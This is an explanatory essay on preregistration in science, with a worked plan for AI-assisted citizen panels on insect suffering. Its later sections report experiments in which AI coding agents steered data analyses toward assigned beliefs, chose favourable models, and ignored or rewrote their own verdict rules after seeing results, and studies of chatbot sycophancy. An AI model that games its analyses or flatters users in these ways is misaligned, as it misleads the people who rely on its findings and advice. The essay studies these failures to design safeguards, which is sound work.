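Research on registered reports shows that when journals commit to publishing a study before its results exist, more negative results appear in print and other researchers rate the work more highly. This research did not test what happens when people commit in advance to believing a result or acting on it, because journals do not ask for this.

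A good review can also give people more reason to believe a study's result. Scheel (2020) argues in *Registered Reports: a process to safeguard high-quality evidence* that a hypothesis upheld in a registered report has survived a process that was very good at finding its flaws. Similarly, a well-reviewed reflection plan would deserve more confidence than a careless one. But that confidence does not commit anyone to accepting whatever comes out. Scientists who trust a registered report can still change their minds when the next study contradicts it.

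The two promises also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. Journals can forbid editors from rejecting a paper over its results because later papers can rebut a wrong finding. A wrong verdict on insect farming could close businesses that did no harm, or leave billions of animals in pain. The proposals by Yudkowsky and Arbital therefore keep a veto over the outcome, which registered reports do not allow.

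A person who reflects alone can promise even less. They can promise to write down the conclusions they reach after a month of reading and argument and show them to a friend, but they cannot promise to find those conclusions convincing.

The public body could promise to publish the verdict, debate it by a fixed date and give written reasons if it decides not to follow it. It might still invent reasons because it dislikes the verdict, but readers could compare those reasons with the plan it approved before the panels met.

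## Vague plans and unreported departures from them

Readers can compare the public body's reasons with its plan only if the plan is clear enough to check and the organisers report where they departed from it. Scientists often leave important choices open in their preregistrations, and often depart from their preregistered plans without saying so in the paper.

### How much a plan leaves open

Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, say a plan should be specific (describing every stage of the study in detail), precise (allowing only one reading of each step) and exhaustive (ruling out anything not in the plan). They give the example of a plan that consists only of the sentence "we will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale", a standard questionnaire. A researcher could follow that plan and still choose which questions to count, how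 to combine the answers into a score and what to do about missing answers.

To measure how far real plans meet these standards, they used a checklist of 34 researcher degrees of freedom that Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016) had compiled, and kept the 29 that a coder can judge from the plan alone. Each gets a score from 0 to 3. One of the 29 concerns outliers, which are values far from the rest of the data. For a trial of a cold remedy, the scoring would work like this:

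| Score | What the plan does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't mention outliers | |
| 1 | Mentions them, but leaves their definition or treatment unclear | "We will deal with extreme recovery times appropriately." |
| 2 | Gives a definition and a treatment that anyone could reproduce | "We will exclude recovery times more than three standard deviations from the group average." |
| 3 | Does the same and excludes every other method | "We will exclude only recovery times more than three standard deviations from the group average, and will use no other method for outliers." |

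Bakker and colleagues compared two forms on the Open Science Framework by each plan's overall score, which is the average of its 29 scores. The structured form had 26 questions with detailed instructions. It was part of a contest that paid researchers $1,000 for publishing a preregistered study, and the contest's staff checked each plan for completeness. The unstructured form gave little guidance. The team drew 53 plans of each kind at random, then dropped one structured plan that had been withdrawn.

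The median score was 0.81 for the structured plans and 0.57 for the unstructured ones. Cliff's delta was 0.49, which means that a randomly chosen structured plan would score higher than a randomly chosen unstructured one about three times in four. But no plan came close to fixing every choice in advance, and the best scored 1.47 out of 3.

The scores for individual choices show what the structured form achieved:

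| Choice | Unstructured: scored 0 | Unstructured: scored 2 or 3 | Structured: scored 0 | Structured: scored 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a significant result | 85% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| How to handle missing data | 81% | 0% | 29% | 6% |
| Which statistical model to use | 38% | 23% | 2% | 33% |
| How to handle outliers | 85% | 9% | 58% | 23% |
| When to stop collecting data | 57% | 4% | 35% | 6% |

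The form's questions mostly led researchers to give partial answers where they would otherwise have said nothing. For example, nearly all the structured plans mentioned a criterion for significance, but only a tenth specified it completely. The form also let researchers commit to a sample of "at least" a certain size, which allows optional stopping.

Two coders counted the hypotheses in each plan and reached the same number for only 14% of plans, although they agreed on about three-quarters of the scores. A sentence that predicts an effect on several outcomes might state one hypothesis or several, so readers are unsure how many tests the researchers planned. Bakker and colleagues accept that coders may need more training, but other teams have also struggled to identify the main hypotheses in psychology papers.

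The comparison has weaknesses. Researchers chose their own form, the coders could see which form they were reading, and the staff check may have improved the structured plans. The scale is also strict. Every plan scored 0 on preventing a switch to a different main outcome, because the coders gave credit only for an explicit promise not to switch. Many researchers probably thought they didn't need to state this. Bakker and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure what an omission means. If a plan doesn't mention outliers, the researchers may intend to keep them all or to decide later.

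### Prose and code

*Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking* (Röseler, 2025) shows that a plan written in prose leaves room for p-hacking, even when the analysis is only a correlation, unless researchers also register their analysis code.

A plan might say "we will test whether people who sleep longer report better moods, using a correlation". The researcher could then use the ordinary correlation coefficient or one based on ranks, keep extreme values or remove them by either of two common rules, and drop people with missing diary entries or average the entries they did make. All 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 analyses would fit the plan. Because their results would be closely related, the risk of at least one false positive would be well below the 46% for 12 independent tests at the 5% level, but it would still exceed 5%.

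Code is more exact than prose because a computer needs an instruction for every step, including those a writer would forget to mention. If the researcher writes a script and tests it on made-up data before collecting real data, only one of the 12 analyses remains. Bakker and colleagues found that some researchers attached scripts when using the structured form, which asked for them, but nobody did when using the unstructured form.

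A script covers only what happens after the data reach it, so a researcher can still recruit extra participants or correct suspicious entries by hand before running it. Moral reflection can be only partly scripted. The organisers of the insect panels could write a program that turns 90 votes into a verdict, but they have to describe the briefings and discussions in words.

### How much detail is enough

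*The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) is the largest check of plans against papers, covering 300 psychology studies. The plans often lacked methodological details. Those written on more comprehensive forms were usually easier for another researcher to carry out, but plans did not become noticeably clearer over the years.

Simonsohn (2024), in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*, objects to how the study compared forms. About 85% of its plans from the Open Science Framework came from the $1,000 contest, whose staff had screened them for completeness and let researchers revise them. The plans that used the shorter AsPredicted form came from ordinary published papers. A gap between the two groups could therefore be due to the screening rather than the forms. Simonsohn says that the paper doesn't tell readers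 about this difference. The study's researchers replied that four of its contributions are separate from his objections. Bakker and colleagues also used structured plans from the contest in their comparison, but they disclosed the screening and discussed it as a limitation.

Simonsohn also argues that a plan should contain only what helps readers detect p-hacking and invented hypotheses, because people seldom read long documents. The 2024 team's own plan ran to 6,247 words. He examined the AsPredicted plan that the team rated worst, at the equivalent of 8 out of 100. It stated the hypothesis, the outcome measure, the two conditions, the analysis and a target of 130 participants. He argues that these details rule out all four freedoms in "False-Positive Psychology", which he co-wrote, although he concedes that the plan didn't mention exclusions and described the analysis imprecisely. Simonsohn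 helped design AsPredicted, so he has an interest in the matter, but readers can check his argument themselves.

The disagreement is largely about whether a reader may fill a gap with the customs of the field. Simonsohn complains that the raters marked plans down for not stating a significance threshold, when nearly everyone in behavioural science uses a two-sided test at 5%. The complaint seems fair, but custom can't fill the gap when a plan leaves out its rules for excluding data, since researchers have no common rule even for discarding slow reaction times. A short plan is adequate where a custom settles the question. AI-assisted moral reflection has hardly any settled customs, so a short reflection plan would leave more open than an equally short plan for a psychology experiment.

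### Departures that papers leave out

A clear plan helps readers only if the researchers follow it or say where they didn't. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked all 27 studies that earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none.

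A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of earlier studies. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues, 2025) found preregistrations for 382 (27%) of 1,403 meta-analyses published in psychology journals in 2021. It compared the plan with the paper for a random 100 of these on 23 decisions, such as which studies to include and how to check for publication bias. The median plan covered 13 of the 23.

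All 100 meta-analyses departed from their plans. The median number of deviations was nine, and the median number that the paper did not disclose was eight. The team sorted the deviations into three types:

- **Modifications**, where the plan and the paper differ. One plan named three methods for detecting publication bias. The authors dropped one of them and added another.
- **Omissions**, where the paper leaves out something in the plan. The plan for a meta-analysis on anorexia named body mass index and anorexia symptoms as the main outcomes, and anxiety, depression and social adjustment as additional ones. The paper did not distinguish between them.
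- **Additions**, where the paper covers something the plan didn't mention. One paper rated the quality of the studies it included, although its plan said nothing about this.

A researcher who leaves a decision out of the plan has to make it later, so vague plans can lead to unreported additions. Only 37% of the plans explained how the researchers would look for publication bias, and 66% of the papers deviated from their plans on this point, mostly by adding to them.

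Not every deviation is suspicious. Adding a check of the included studies' quality, for example, is good practice. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues also did not test whether any of the deviations changed a result, and their coders agreed only moderately on some items. But researchers had updated 35 of the plans after finishing the study or submitting it to a journal, which made those plans harder to use as evidence. Sandoval-Lentisco's team ignored the late versions. A reader who opened only the latest one might have thought that the researchers had followed their plan all along.

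Van den Akker and colleagues also found frequent undisclosed deviations in the 300 psychology studies, mainly in data collection, statistical models and participant exclusions. The matched comparison that found almost equal shares of positive results in preregistered and ordinary psychology papers drew its preregistered studies from these 300. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, a summary of both projects, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues conclude that preregistration did not appear to prevent p-hacking. Vague plans and undisclosed deviations would help explain this, although differences in how the team counted results could also have hidden a benefit.

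### Software that compares plans with papers

Peer reviewers could catch undisclosed deviations, but many don't check for them. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had examined a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Comparing two long documents line by line is slow, so authors may also miss their own deviations.

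RegCheck is a free tool that uses a language model to help compare papers with their preregistered plans. The user uploads both documents and chooses topics to compare, such as sample size or main outcome. The software divides the documents into short passages and finds those closest in meaning to each topic. A language model then uses these passages to label the topic "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence". By default, it handles each topic separately so that one judgment doesn't influence the next. The report links every judgment to the exact passages so that the user can check it.

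Cummins and colleagues give the example of an invented diabetes trial. The registry entry gives the main outcome as the change in average blood sugar, but the paper reports the share of patients who got below a target. The paper also excludes patients whose kidney function is below 45 on a standard measure, whereas the registered limit was 30. A tired reviewer could easily miss both changes. The tool also flags that the trial enrolled 212 patients instead of 300, which the paper openly attributes to slow recruitment. An expert still has to decide which of these differences matter.

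As of July 2026, Cummins and colleagues did not guarantee RegCheck's accuracy and told users to verify its output. They report good impressions from their own testing and are comparing RegCheck with human raters. Experts disagree about what counts as a deviation, which makes any such test difficult, so the team wants RegCheck to agree with people at least as often as people agree with one another. That standard is modest where people often disagree.

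Software of this kind could compare the insect panels' transcripts with the plan, but the comparison could be no more precise than the plan. If the plan specifies only "arguments on both sides", nearly any set of arguments matches it.

### When a departure improves a study

Researchers sometimes ought to depart from their plan. Bakker and colleagues revised their own plan until a colleague gave it full marks on their scale, but they still had to depart from it and draw again when their first draw of 250 registrations yielded only 31 suitable unstructured plans. Stopping at 31 would have followed the plan's wording more closely but left them with too few plans to compare.

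In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, Lakens (2024) judges a departure by its effect on the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test. A conclusion is valid if the analysis supports it. A test is severe, in Deborah Mayo's philosophy of statistics, if a false prediction would probably fail it. If a remedy does nothing, the claim that it works has a 95% chance of failing a single planned test at the 5% level. That chance drops to 39% when a researcher uses all four freedoms in Simmons and colleagues' simulation, even if the published p-value looks identical.

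Lakens discusses five occasions for departing from a plan. Applied to an invented trial of a cold remedy, they might look like this:

| Occasion | What happens | What the departure does |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | A flood destroys one clinic's records, and the researchers analyse the other clinics | Loses some data, but a flood doesn't depend on whether the remedy works |
| Error in the plan | The plan excludes people over 6, and the rest of the document shows that the researchers meant 60 | Makes the conclusion valid at almost no cost in severity |
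| Missing information | The plan ignores people who drop out, and the researchers choose a method after seeing the results | Can make the test much less severe |
| Violated assumption | The planned test requires evenly spread recovery times, but they are badly skewed | Improves validity, and costs severity if the researchers also try several replacements |
| Failed background assumption | Blood tests show that half the participants never took the remedy, and the researchers analyse only those who did | Brings the test closer to the remedy's real effect, but people who take their pills may differ from those who don't |

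A departure can even make a test more severe, for instance if researchers adopt a stricter significance threshold than they had planned. Lakens therefore wants researchers to report each departure along with its likely effect on severity and validity. Willroth and Atherton similarly argue in *Best Laid Plans* (2024) that preregistration stays useful when researchers deviate, as long as they document the deviations well, which most psychologists do not. Economists seem to agree. In the survey by Imai and colleagues, 83% accepted disclosed deviations, though they differed sharply over how large these could be.

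The blog post *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Error Statistics, 2026) endorses Lakens's view that the point of preregistration is to help people evaluate how severe a test was. Rubin (2025) argues that in some cases it doesn't. The hardest case for Lakens seems to be a departure from the plan that the data prompted. To work out the severity of the resulting test, a reader needs to know which other results would have prompted other departures, and the plan doesn't contain that information.

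### Correcting the statistics afterwards

Sarfati and Vilfort, in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, ask researchers to describe a "deviation set" for each unplanned estimate, meaning all the possible results that would have led them to report it. The usual formulas are wrong for such an estimate because they assume that the researcher would have reported it whatever the results. Sarfati and Vilfort instead calculate confidence intervals from a bell curve cut off at the edges of the deviation set.

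As a simplified example, suppose a researcher would have reported an unplanned estimate only if it was significant at the 5% level, meaning at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimate is 2.2 standard errors from zero, which gives an ordinary p-value of 0.028. If there were no real effect, only 5% of such estimates would be reported, and 56% of those (0.028 ÷ 0.05) would be at least 2.2 standard errors from zero. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.56, so the estimate is no evidence of an effect. An estimate 4 standard errors from zero would still be convincing, because its corrected p-value would be about 0.001.

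A departure from the plan needs no correction if the data did not cause it, as when a better statistical method has appeared or the plan contained an oversight. It also needs no correction if the data that caused it are independent of the new estimate, as when a pilot study on different people prompts the change.

Sarfati and Vilfort applied their method to a study of whether more sleep helps poor city workers. The study's researchers had planned to measure net savings, but they emphasised deposits instead because participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended. Sarfati and Vilfort tried three deviation sets that fit the sleep paper's wording, and the corrections ranged from none to an economically important change.

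The method relies on researchers' accounts of what they would have done with other data, and Gelman and Loken's example of the clothing study suggests how unreliable these accounts can be. According to Sarfati and Vilfort, the results are still valid, though less precise, if a researcher can describe only the part of the deviation set close to the actual data. Journals could also adopt a common default, such as assuming that researchers report unplanned findings only when the findings are significant at the 5% level.

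A group reflecting on a moral question rarely has a standard error to correct, but it can still say whether the results influenced its decision to depart from the plan. If the insect panels' organisers want to change their plan, they should say whether they would have made the same change had the votes gone the other way.

### Scoring the insect panels' plan

Bakker and colleagues' coders score individual choices, so one item of a plan can settle one choice and leave another open. Three choices in the organisers' plan score as follows:

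| Choice | What the plan says | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How to turn six panel results into a verdict (item 7) | "Adopt the view if at least four of the six panels endorse it" | 2 |
| What members read (item 3) | A fixed order of briefings, ending with "arguments on both sides" | 1 |
| What to do about missing votes (item 5) | Nothing | 0 |

The verdict rule is clear, since anyone given the six results would reach the same verdict. The rule doesn't score 3 because the plan never excludes other rules, such as accepting two of the first three panels. Adding the sentence "The organisers will use this rule and no other, whatever the votes" would fix that.

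The briefings score 1 because the plan doesn't specify which arguments members will read, who will write them or how much space each side will get. They would score 2 only if the organisers attached the full text.

Missing votes could decide the verdict. Item 5 requires at least eight yes votes. Suppose two members of a panel go home early and the other 13 vote 7 to 6 in favour of a view. The view falls short of eight votes but has the support of a majority of those voting. The organisers could defend either verdict after seeing the vote.

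If two members of every panel miss the final vote, and each remaining member is equally likely to vote yes or no, a panel has a 29% chance of reaching eight yes votes and a 50% chance of reaching a majority of those voting. The chance that at least four of the six panels endorse the view is 6% if the organisers require eight votes and 34% if they accept a majority. The plan allows either rule, so readers could not cite it to object to the organisers' choice.

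A version of item 5 that would score 3 might read:

> Each member votes yes or no in private before the first session and after the last. A panel endorses the view if more than half of the valid final votes are yes. A blank ballot is not a valid vote, and a tie is not an endorsement. If fewer than 12 members hand in a final ballot, the organisers will replace the panel with a new one from the same lottery, without opening its ballots. They will report how many members left each panel. They will use no other method to turn votes into a panel's result.

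With all 15 members voting, this gives the same answer as the original. It also makes whether a panel is replaced depend on the number of ballots, which the organisers can count without knowing how anyone voted. It can't stop members from leaving because they dislike the direction of the discussion, and that could skew the votes of those who stay. Publishing the number who left at least warns readers of the possibility.

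The scale measures how well readers can hold the organisers to their plan, not whether the plan is fair. The organisers could get the full score of 3 for the briefings by attaching a text in favour of insects and promising to use nothing else, so outside reviewers would still have to judge the plan's fairness.

The plan also needs a procedure for departures. Suppose the company behind the AI assistant withdraws the named model after the third panel. The organisers can no longer follow item 4, and their reason for replacing the model has nothing to do with the votes. Their choice of replacement could still be suspicious, because they know how three panels voted and might expect one model to be more sympathetic to insects than another. They could give the choice to someone who hasn't seen the votes, and publish the date, the reason and the new model's name before the fourth panel meets.

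## AI systems as analysts and assistants under a plan

Both the original AI model and its replacement could favour one answer even if nobody asked them to. An AI system has to decide whatever a plan leaves open, and how people describe the task can affect what it decides. Researchers have measured this most precisely in data analysis, where they can give AI agents (systems that write and run their own code to complete a task) the same data many times and change only the instructions.

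### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, chose four questions on which scientists disagree: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote short descriptions of two scientists with opposing beliefs and gave each AI agent one description. They also asked every agent to analyse the data rigorously, and did not ask any agent for a particular result.

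Each agent then worked through the same steps:

1. It fitted ten statistical models to the data and recorded the results.
2. It reviewed the results so far, explained what it would change, and fitted ten more. It repeated this until it had completed ten rounds and 100 models.
3. It chose one of the 100 as its main finding.
4. A second agent checked the chosen analysis and repaired faults in it. A third, running on another company's model, decided whether any remaining error was serious enough to make the result untrustworthy.

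Running 20 agents for each belief on each question produced 160 reports. Miao and colleagues based their results on the 137 (86%) that passed the final review.

Agents with opposing beliefs reached systematically different answers on all four questions. On immigration, they estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point, and the two sides' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. The gap was 2.8 points among 42 of the human teams that had analysed the same survey, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. The human figure is uncertain because critics dispute whether the teams' prior views affected their results at all, but the agents' gap doesn't depend on that dispute. The two sides still differed by 0.8 points after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any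 real link for the agents to find.

The agents' disagreement also looked more certain than the human teams' disagreement. The gap between the two sides' z-statistics was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams.

A reader would struggle to spot the influence of belief in any single report. Reports from the two sides passed the AI review at similar rates. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that AI agents had produced them. In 31 cases (78%), at least two of the three found no major error. The reviewers agreed with one another only modestly, so a pass from any one of them is weak evidence that an analysis is sound.

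Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so someone could commission a report from each side for less than four dollars and publish the one they liked.

### How the gap opened

Miao and colleagues could see how the disagreement arose because they had kept every model each agent fitted, not just the one it reported. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs produced nearly identical results. The gap then widened each round as the agents chose what to try next, a process Miao and colleagues call exploration. In one case, two agents responded in different but defensible ways to almost the same small negative estimates from a simple model. The agent with anti-immigration views took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent with pro-immigration views suspected that other differences between countries were distorting the result, and planned to adjust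 for them.

Over many rounds, such responses led the agents to choose different measures of immigration. Models that counted the immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while models that counted new arrivals were much more likely to give positive ones. Agents with pro-immigration views had about twice the odds of using arrivals. Borjas and Breznau had identified this choice as one of five that separated the human teams.

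The second route was selection. When the agents chose one model to report, they tended to pick one whose result was closer to their assigned belief than the average result from their final round. Both routes contributed substantially on all four questions.

In a further experiment, Miao and colleagues required every agent to report the same quantity, the effect of the number of immigrants already present on a combined score of support for welfare. This fixed the outcome and the immigration measure, but agents with opposing beliefs still gave different answers because they could choose the countries, the years, the statistical method and the factors to adjust for. A plan that names what to measure but not how to measure it leaves those choices open.

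### An instruction to favour the hypothesis

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used the same immigration question and had a different result. It tested Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Each agent wrote an analysis plan of up to 750 words before using the data, then carried it out and reached one of three conclusions: the data support the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy, they don't support it, or they can't test it.

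Some runs gave the agent neutral instructions. Others began by telling it that it believed the hypothesis and wanted tougher immigration laws. A third set told it to look among defensible analyses for the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Runs with a verdict of "support" | Neutral instructions | Stated belief | Instruction to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
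| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief barely changed the agents' estimates, and the small rise in supporting verdicts could easily be chance. The instruction to favour the hypothesis raised Claude Code's share of supporting verdicts from 10% to 90%, but its estimates hardly changed. The share of its models showing a significant negative effect rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could also be chance. Claude Code mostly changed what it concluded from its estimates. In one run, after seeing the results, it adopted a new rule that counted 16 of 18 estimates in the right direction as support. In another, it treated a p-value of 0.10 as sufficient.

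Alizadeh and colleagues trace the change to missing verdict rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the instruction to favour the hypothesis, only 8 did. Of the 12 plans without a rule, at least 10 ended in support, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral plans without one. Subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for plans that did have a rule:

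| Claude Code's runs | Plan contains a verdict rule | Plan contains no verdict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | 0 of 11 support | 2 of 9 support |
| Instruction to favour the hypothesis | 6 to 8 of 8 support | 10 to 12 of 12 support |

Under neutral instructions, only plans without a verdict rule led to support, but two cases are too few to prove much. Under the instruction to favour the hypothesis, most runs ended in support whether or not the plan had a rule, so missing rules can't explain most of the increase in support. The comparison also wasn't randomised. Claude Code read the instruction before writing the plan, so the instruction may have led it to leave out the rule. Codex wrote no verdict rule in any of its 20 neutral plans, yet only 3 of those runs ended in support.

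A better explanation is that Claude Code often didn't apply the rules it had written. A rule for deciding the verdict is useful only if whoever announces the verdict has to use it. Under neutral instructions, 10 of Claude Code's 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 2 when it was instructed to favour the hypothesis.

### Why the studies may disagree about beliefs

The agents in the first study responded strongly to a stated belief, while those in the second barely responded. Several differences between the studies could explain this, and no experiment has separated their effects.

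The most interesting difference between the two studies is that Alizadeh's agents had a plan. They committed to a design before seeing any results and were told not to tune their findings. Miao's agents had no plan, and their instructions restated their beliefs at the start of every round. The first round of Miao's experiment comes closest to a plan, because the agents had not yet seen any results, and the gap in that round was close to zero. Both studies may therefore show that a belief has little effect until the agent sees results it can react to. Plans can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Code fit 2.6 times as many models as it had planned.

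The studies also measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, which hides the effect of selecting a favourite. They compared agents that held a belief with agents that had none, whereas Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap. They also used newer AI models. The agents in the first study ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, although a repeat with GPT-5.4 gave a similar gap.

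Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, provide the largest test, with 4,946 runs. They used four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from the Qwen3 family) and three questions, including whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. They fixed the target quantity in advance. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible only modestly changed how often agents supported it, but encouraging agents to search for support had a large effect. The support rate was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most insistent encouragement than under the most sceptical instructions, depending on the question.

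Asher and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex would p-hack. Miao and colleagues describe the result as similar: explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate their estimates, but a prompt that merely leaned towards an answer had little effect. On balance, an instruction to find support is a much greater danger than a stated opinion, though opinions can matter when an agent works without a plan and sees its results as it goes. Developers have since released stronger models, which may respond differently. Even among the models tested, the same instruction greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts but barely affected Codex's.

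### What reviewers need to see

Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs when the instructions were neutral or stated a belief, but 53% and 57% under the two kinds of instructions that encouraged a search for support. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between instructions but did not close it.

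The reviewers in the Miao study, by contrast, read only a summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, and they rejected the two sides about equally often. Reviewers can't tell from a summary whether an agent tried 99 other models. The comparison is imperfect, because agents encouraged to search for support also made cruder mistakes that are easier to catch, such as overstating their findings. Still, anyone who wants to know whether an AI system steered an analysis should ask for the whole record.

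A detailed method can also narrow the range of results. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team that had studied the referees, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. This test covered only one method, and the models may have seen the question's published answer in training.

### What a plan for an AI system should contain

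Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents turns these concerns into entries on a form. Besides the history of trial runs, it asks researchers to record:

- the exact version of the model, not just its brand name, and the settings that control randomness and length
- every instruction, word for word
- what to do when the model refuses or gives an unusable answer
- the rule for interpreting the results
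- the version and instructions of any AI model that scores the answers

Researchers confirm that they have not started collecting data. Vaccaro encourages them to archive all of the model's inputs and outputs, because a company can change a model's behaviour without changing the model's name. A plan may include decisions that depend on early results, as long as it states them as rules. For example, researchers might commit to using easier questions if fewer than 20% of the pilot answers are correct.

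Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes a plan more necessary, because little else limits how many versions researchers try. Another objection is that researchers can publish their code for others to rerun, but the code reproduces only the version the researchers kept.

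Vaccaro wrote the template for studies of AI systems. Most of its entries also apply to the insect panels, where the AI system is part of the procedure. The panels add one source of variation, because no form can fix in advance what members say to the assistant.

### Assistants that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them. It matters for moral reflection because people usually begin with an opinion, and an assistant that echoes it gives them no reason to reconsider.

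Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude, the company's chatbot, what they should do. An automatic grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations, with rates of 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, twice the rate when they didn't.

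These figures have limits. Anthropic was assessing its own product, the grader was another Claude model, and staff checked only a small subset of the grader's judgments by hand. Claude's users are not typical of the public. Newer versions also behaved better. When Anthropic had models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Insect suffering is a different topic, but like relationships and spirituality, it raises questions whose answers an assistant cannot simply look up.

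Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, including agreeing with a false claim, praising someone too much and holding back criticism. Rates measured under different definitions can't be compared. For the same reason, a plan that only tells the assistant not to be sycophantic would leave reviewers to decide afterwards what the word meant.

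Agreeable advice also affects the people who receive it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people who consulted a sycophantic AI system about a personal conflict became less willing to repair it and more convinced that they were right, yet rated its answers as better. Anthropic cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute in which people were very likely to adopt AI guidance, whether the stakes were low or high. Anthropic's own analysis of conversations can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, but Teng and colleagues found that a short conversation with a chatbot given hidden instructions shifted people's moral ratings.

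Sycophancy can change a verdict even if the assistant favours neither side. Suppose a panel begins with 7 members in favour of giving insect suffering substantial weight and 8 against, and that a thorough discussion would persuade 3 of the opponents and lose 1 of the supporters. The panel would then endorse the view with 9 votes. If the assistant instead agreed with everyone and nobody changed their mind, the panel would stay at 7 and fail to endorse it, so the result would depend entirely on whom the lottery picked.

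### Rewriting items 4 and 7

Under item 4 of the insect plan, the assistant must ask questions and recommend no view. That would stop it from openly taking sides, but both routes in the Miao study, exploration and selection, have plausible counterparts in conversation. Exploration would be the assistant's choice of what to raise next. If a member doubts that insects feel pain, the assistant could follow its instructions while asking only about weaknesses in the evidence for pain. Selection would be its choice of which points to include when it sums up the discussion before the vote. The experiments don't show that this happens in moral conversation, but they show that an instruction to be rigorous isn't enough to prevent it in data analysis.

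The organisers could expand item 4 as follows:

| What item 4 should fix | What the organisers could write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and settings, and who chooses a replacement | Claude Code and Codex reacted very differently to the same instruction |
| Instructions | The complete text, with no mention of the organisers' views or of earlier panels' votes | Instructions to favour an answer can change verdicts, and stated beliefs sometimes affect results |
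| Topics | A list of considerations on both sides that the assistant must raise with every panel | Limits exploration |
| Summaries | None before the vote, or one that covers every item on the list | Limits selection |
| Disagreement | When a member objects, the assistant corrects any factual error and otherwise restates the point once, without praise | Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back |
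| Breaches | A list of observable acts, such as praising an opinion, and the number that disqualifies a panel | Researchers don't agree on what sycophancy means |
| Records | Full transcripts, for a reviewer who doesn't know the votes | A summary hides what the assistant left out |

These rules make the assistant less able to follow a member's own line of thought, because it has to work through a list. The chatbot sessions in the experiment by Li and colleagues improved discussions only modestly, and a tightly scripted assistant might not achieve even that. The organisers could fix the topics and let the assistant word its own questions, but the sessions would then vary somewhat between panels.

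If the organisers use a model released after the plan's date, as Thomas and colleagues recommend for experiments, they won't know how often it gives in to pushback. They could commit in the plan to having someone else test the model in practice conversations before the first panel meets, and to using it only if it meets a standard they published beforehand.

Item 7 already states a verdict rule, which is more than many of Claude Code's plans did. But Claude Code's runs also show that a rule in a plan may have no effect on the conclusion. If officials who sympathise with insects asked an AI system to write up a result of three endorsements out of six, it might describe the panels as broadly supportive without misreporting a single vote. Item 7 should therefore say who applies the rule and what the announcement must contain:

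> The public body will adopt the view if, and only if, at least four of the six panels endorse it. Two clerks who took no part in the panels will count the ballots and apply this rule without help from any AI system. The announcement will open with the number of panels that endorsed the view and the full text of this rule. The organisers will use no other rule, whatever the votes.

An AI system could still draft the rest of the announcement, since readers could compare its description with the six results. Readers could not use those results to tell whether the assistant that talked to the panels had swayed the members, because its influence would already be in the votes, even if the clerks counted them correctly.

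## Why advance commitment helps in science, and whether the reasons hold in ethics

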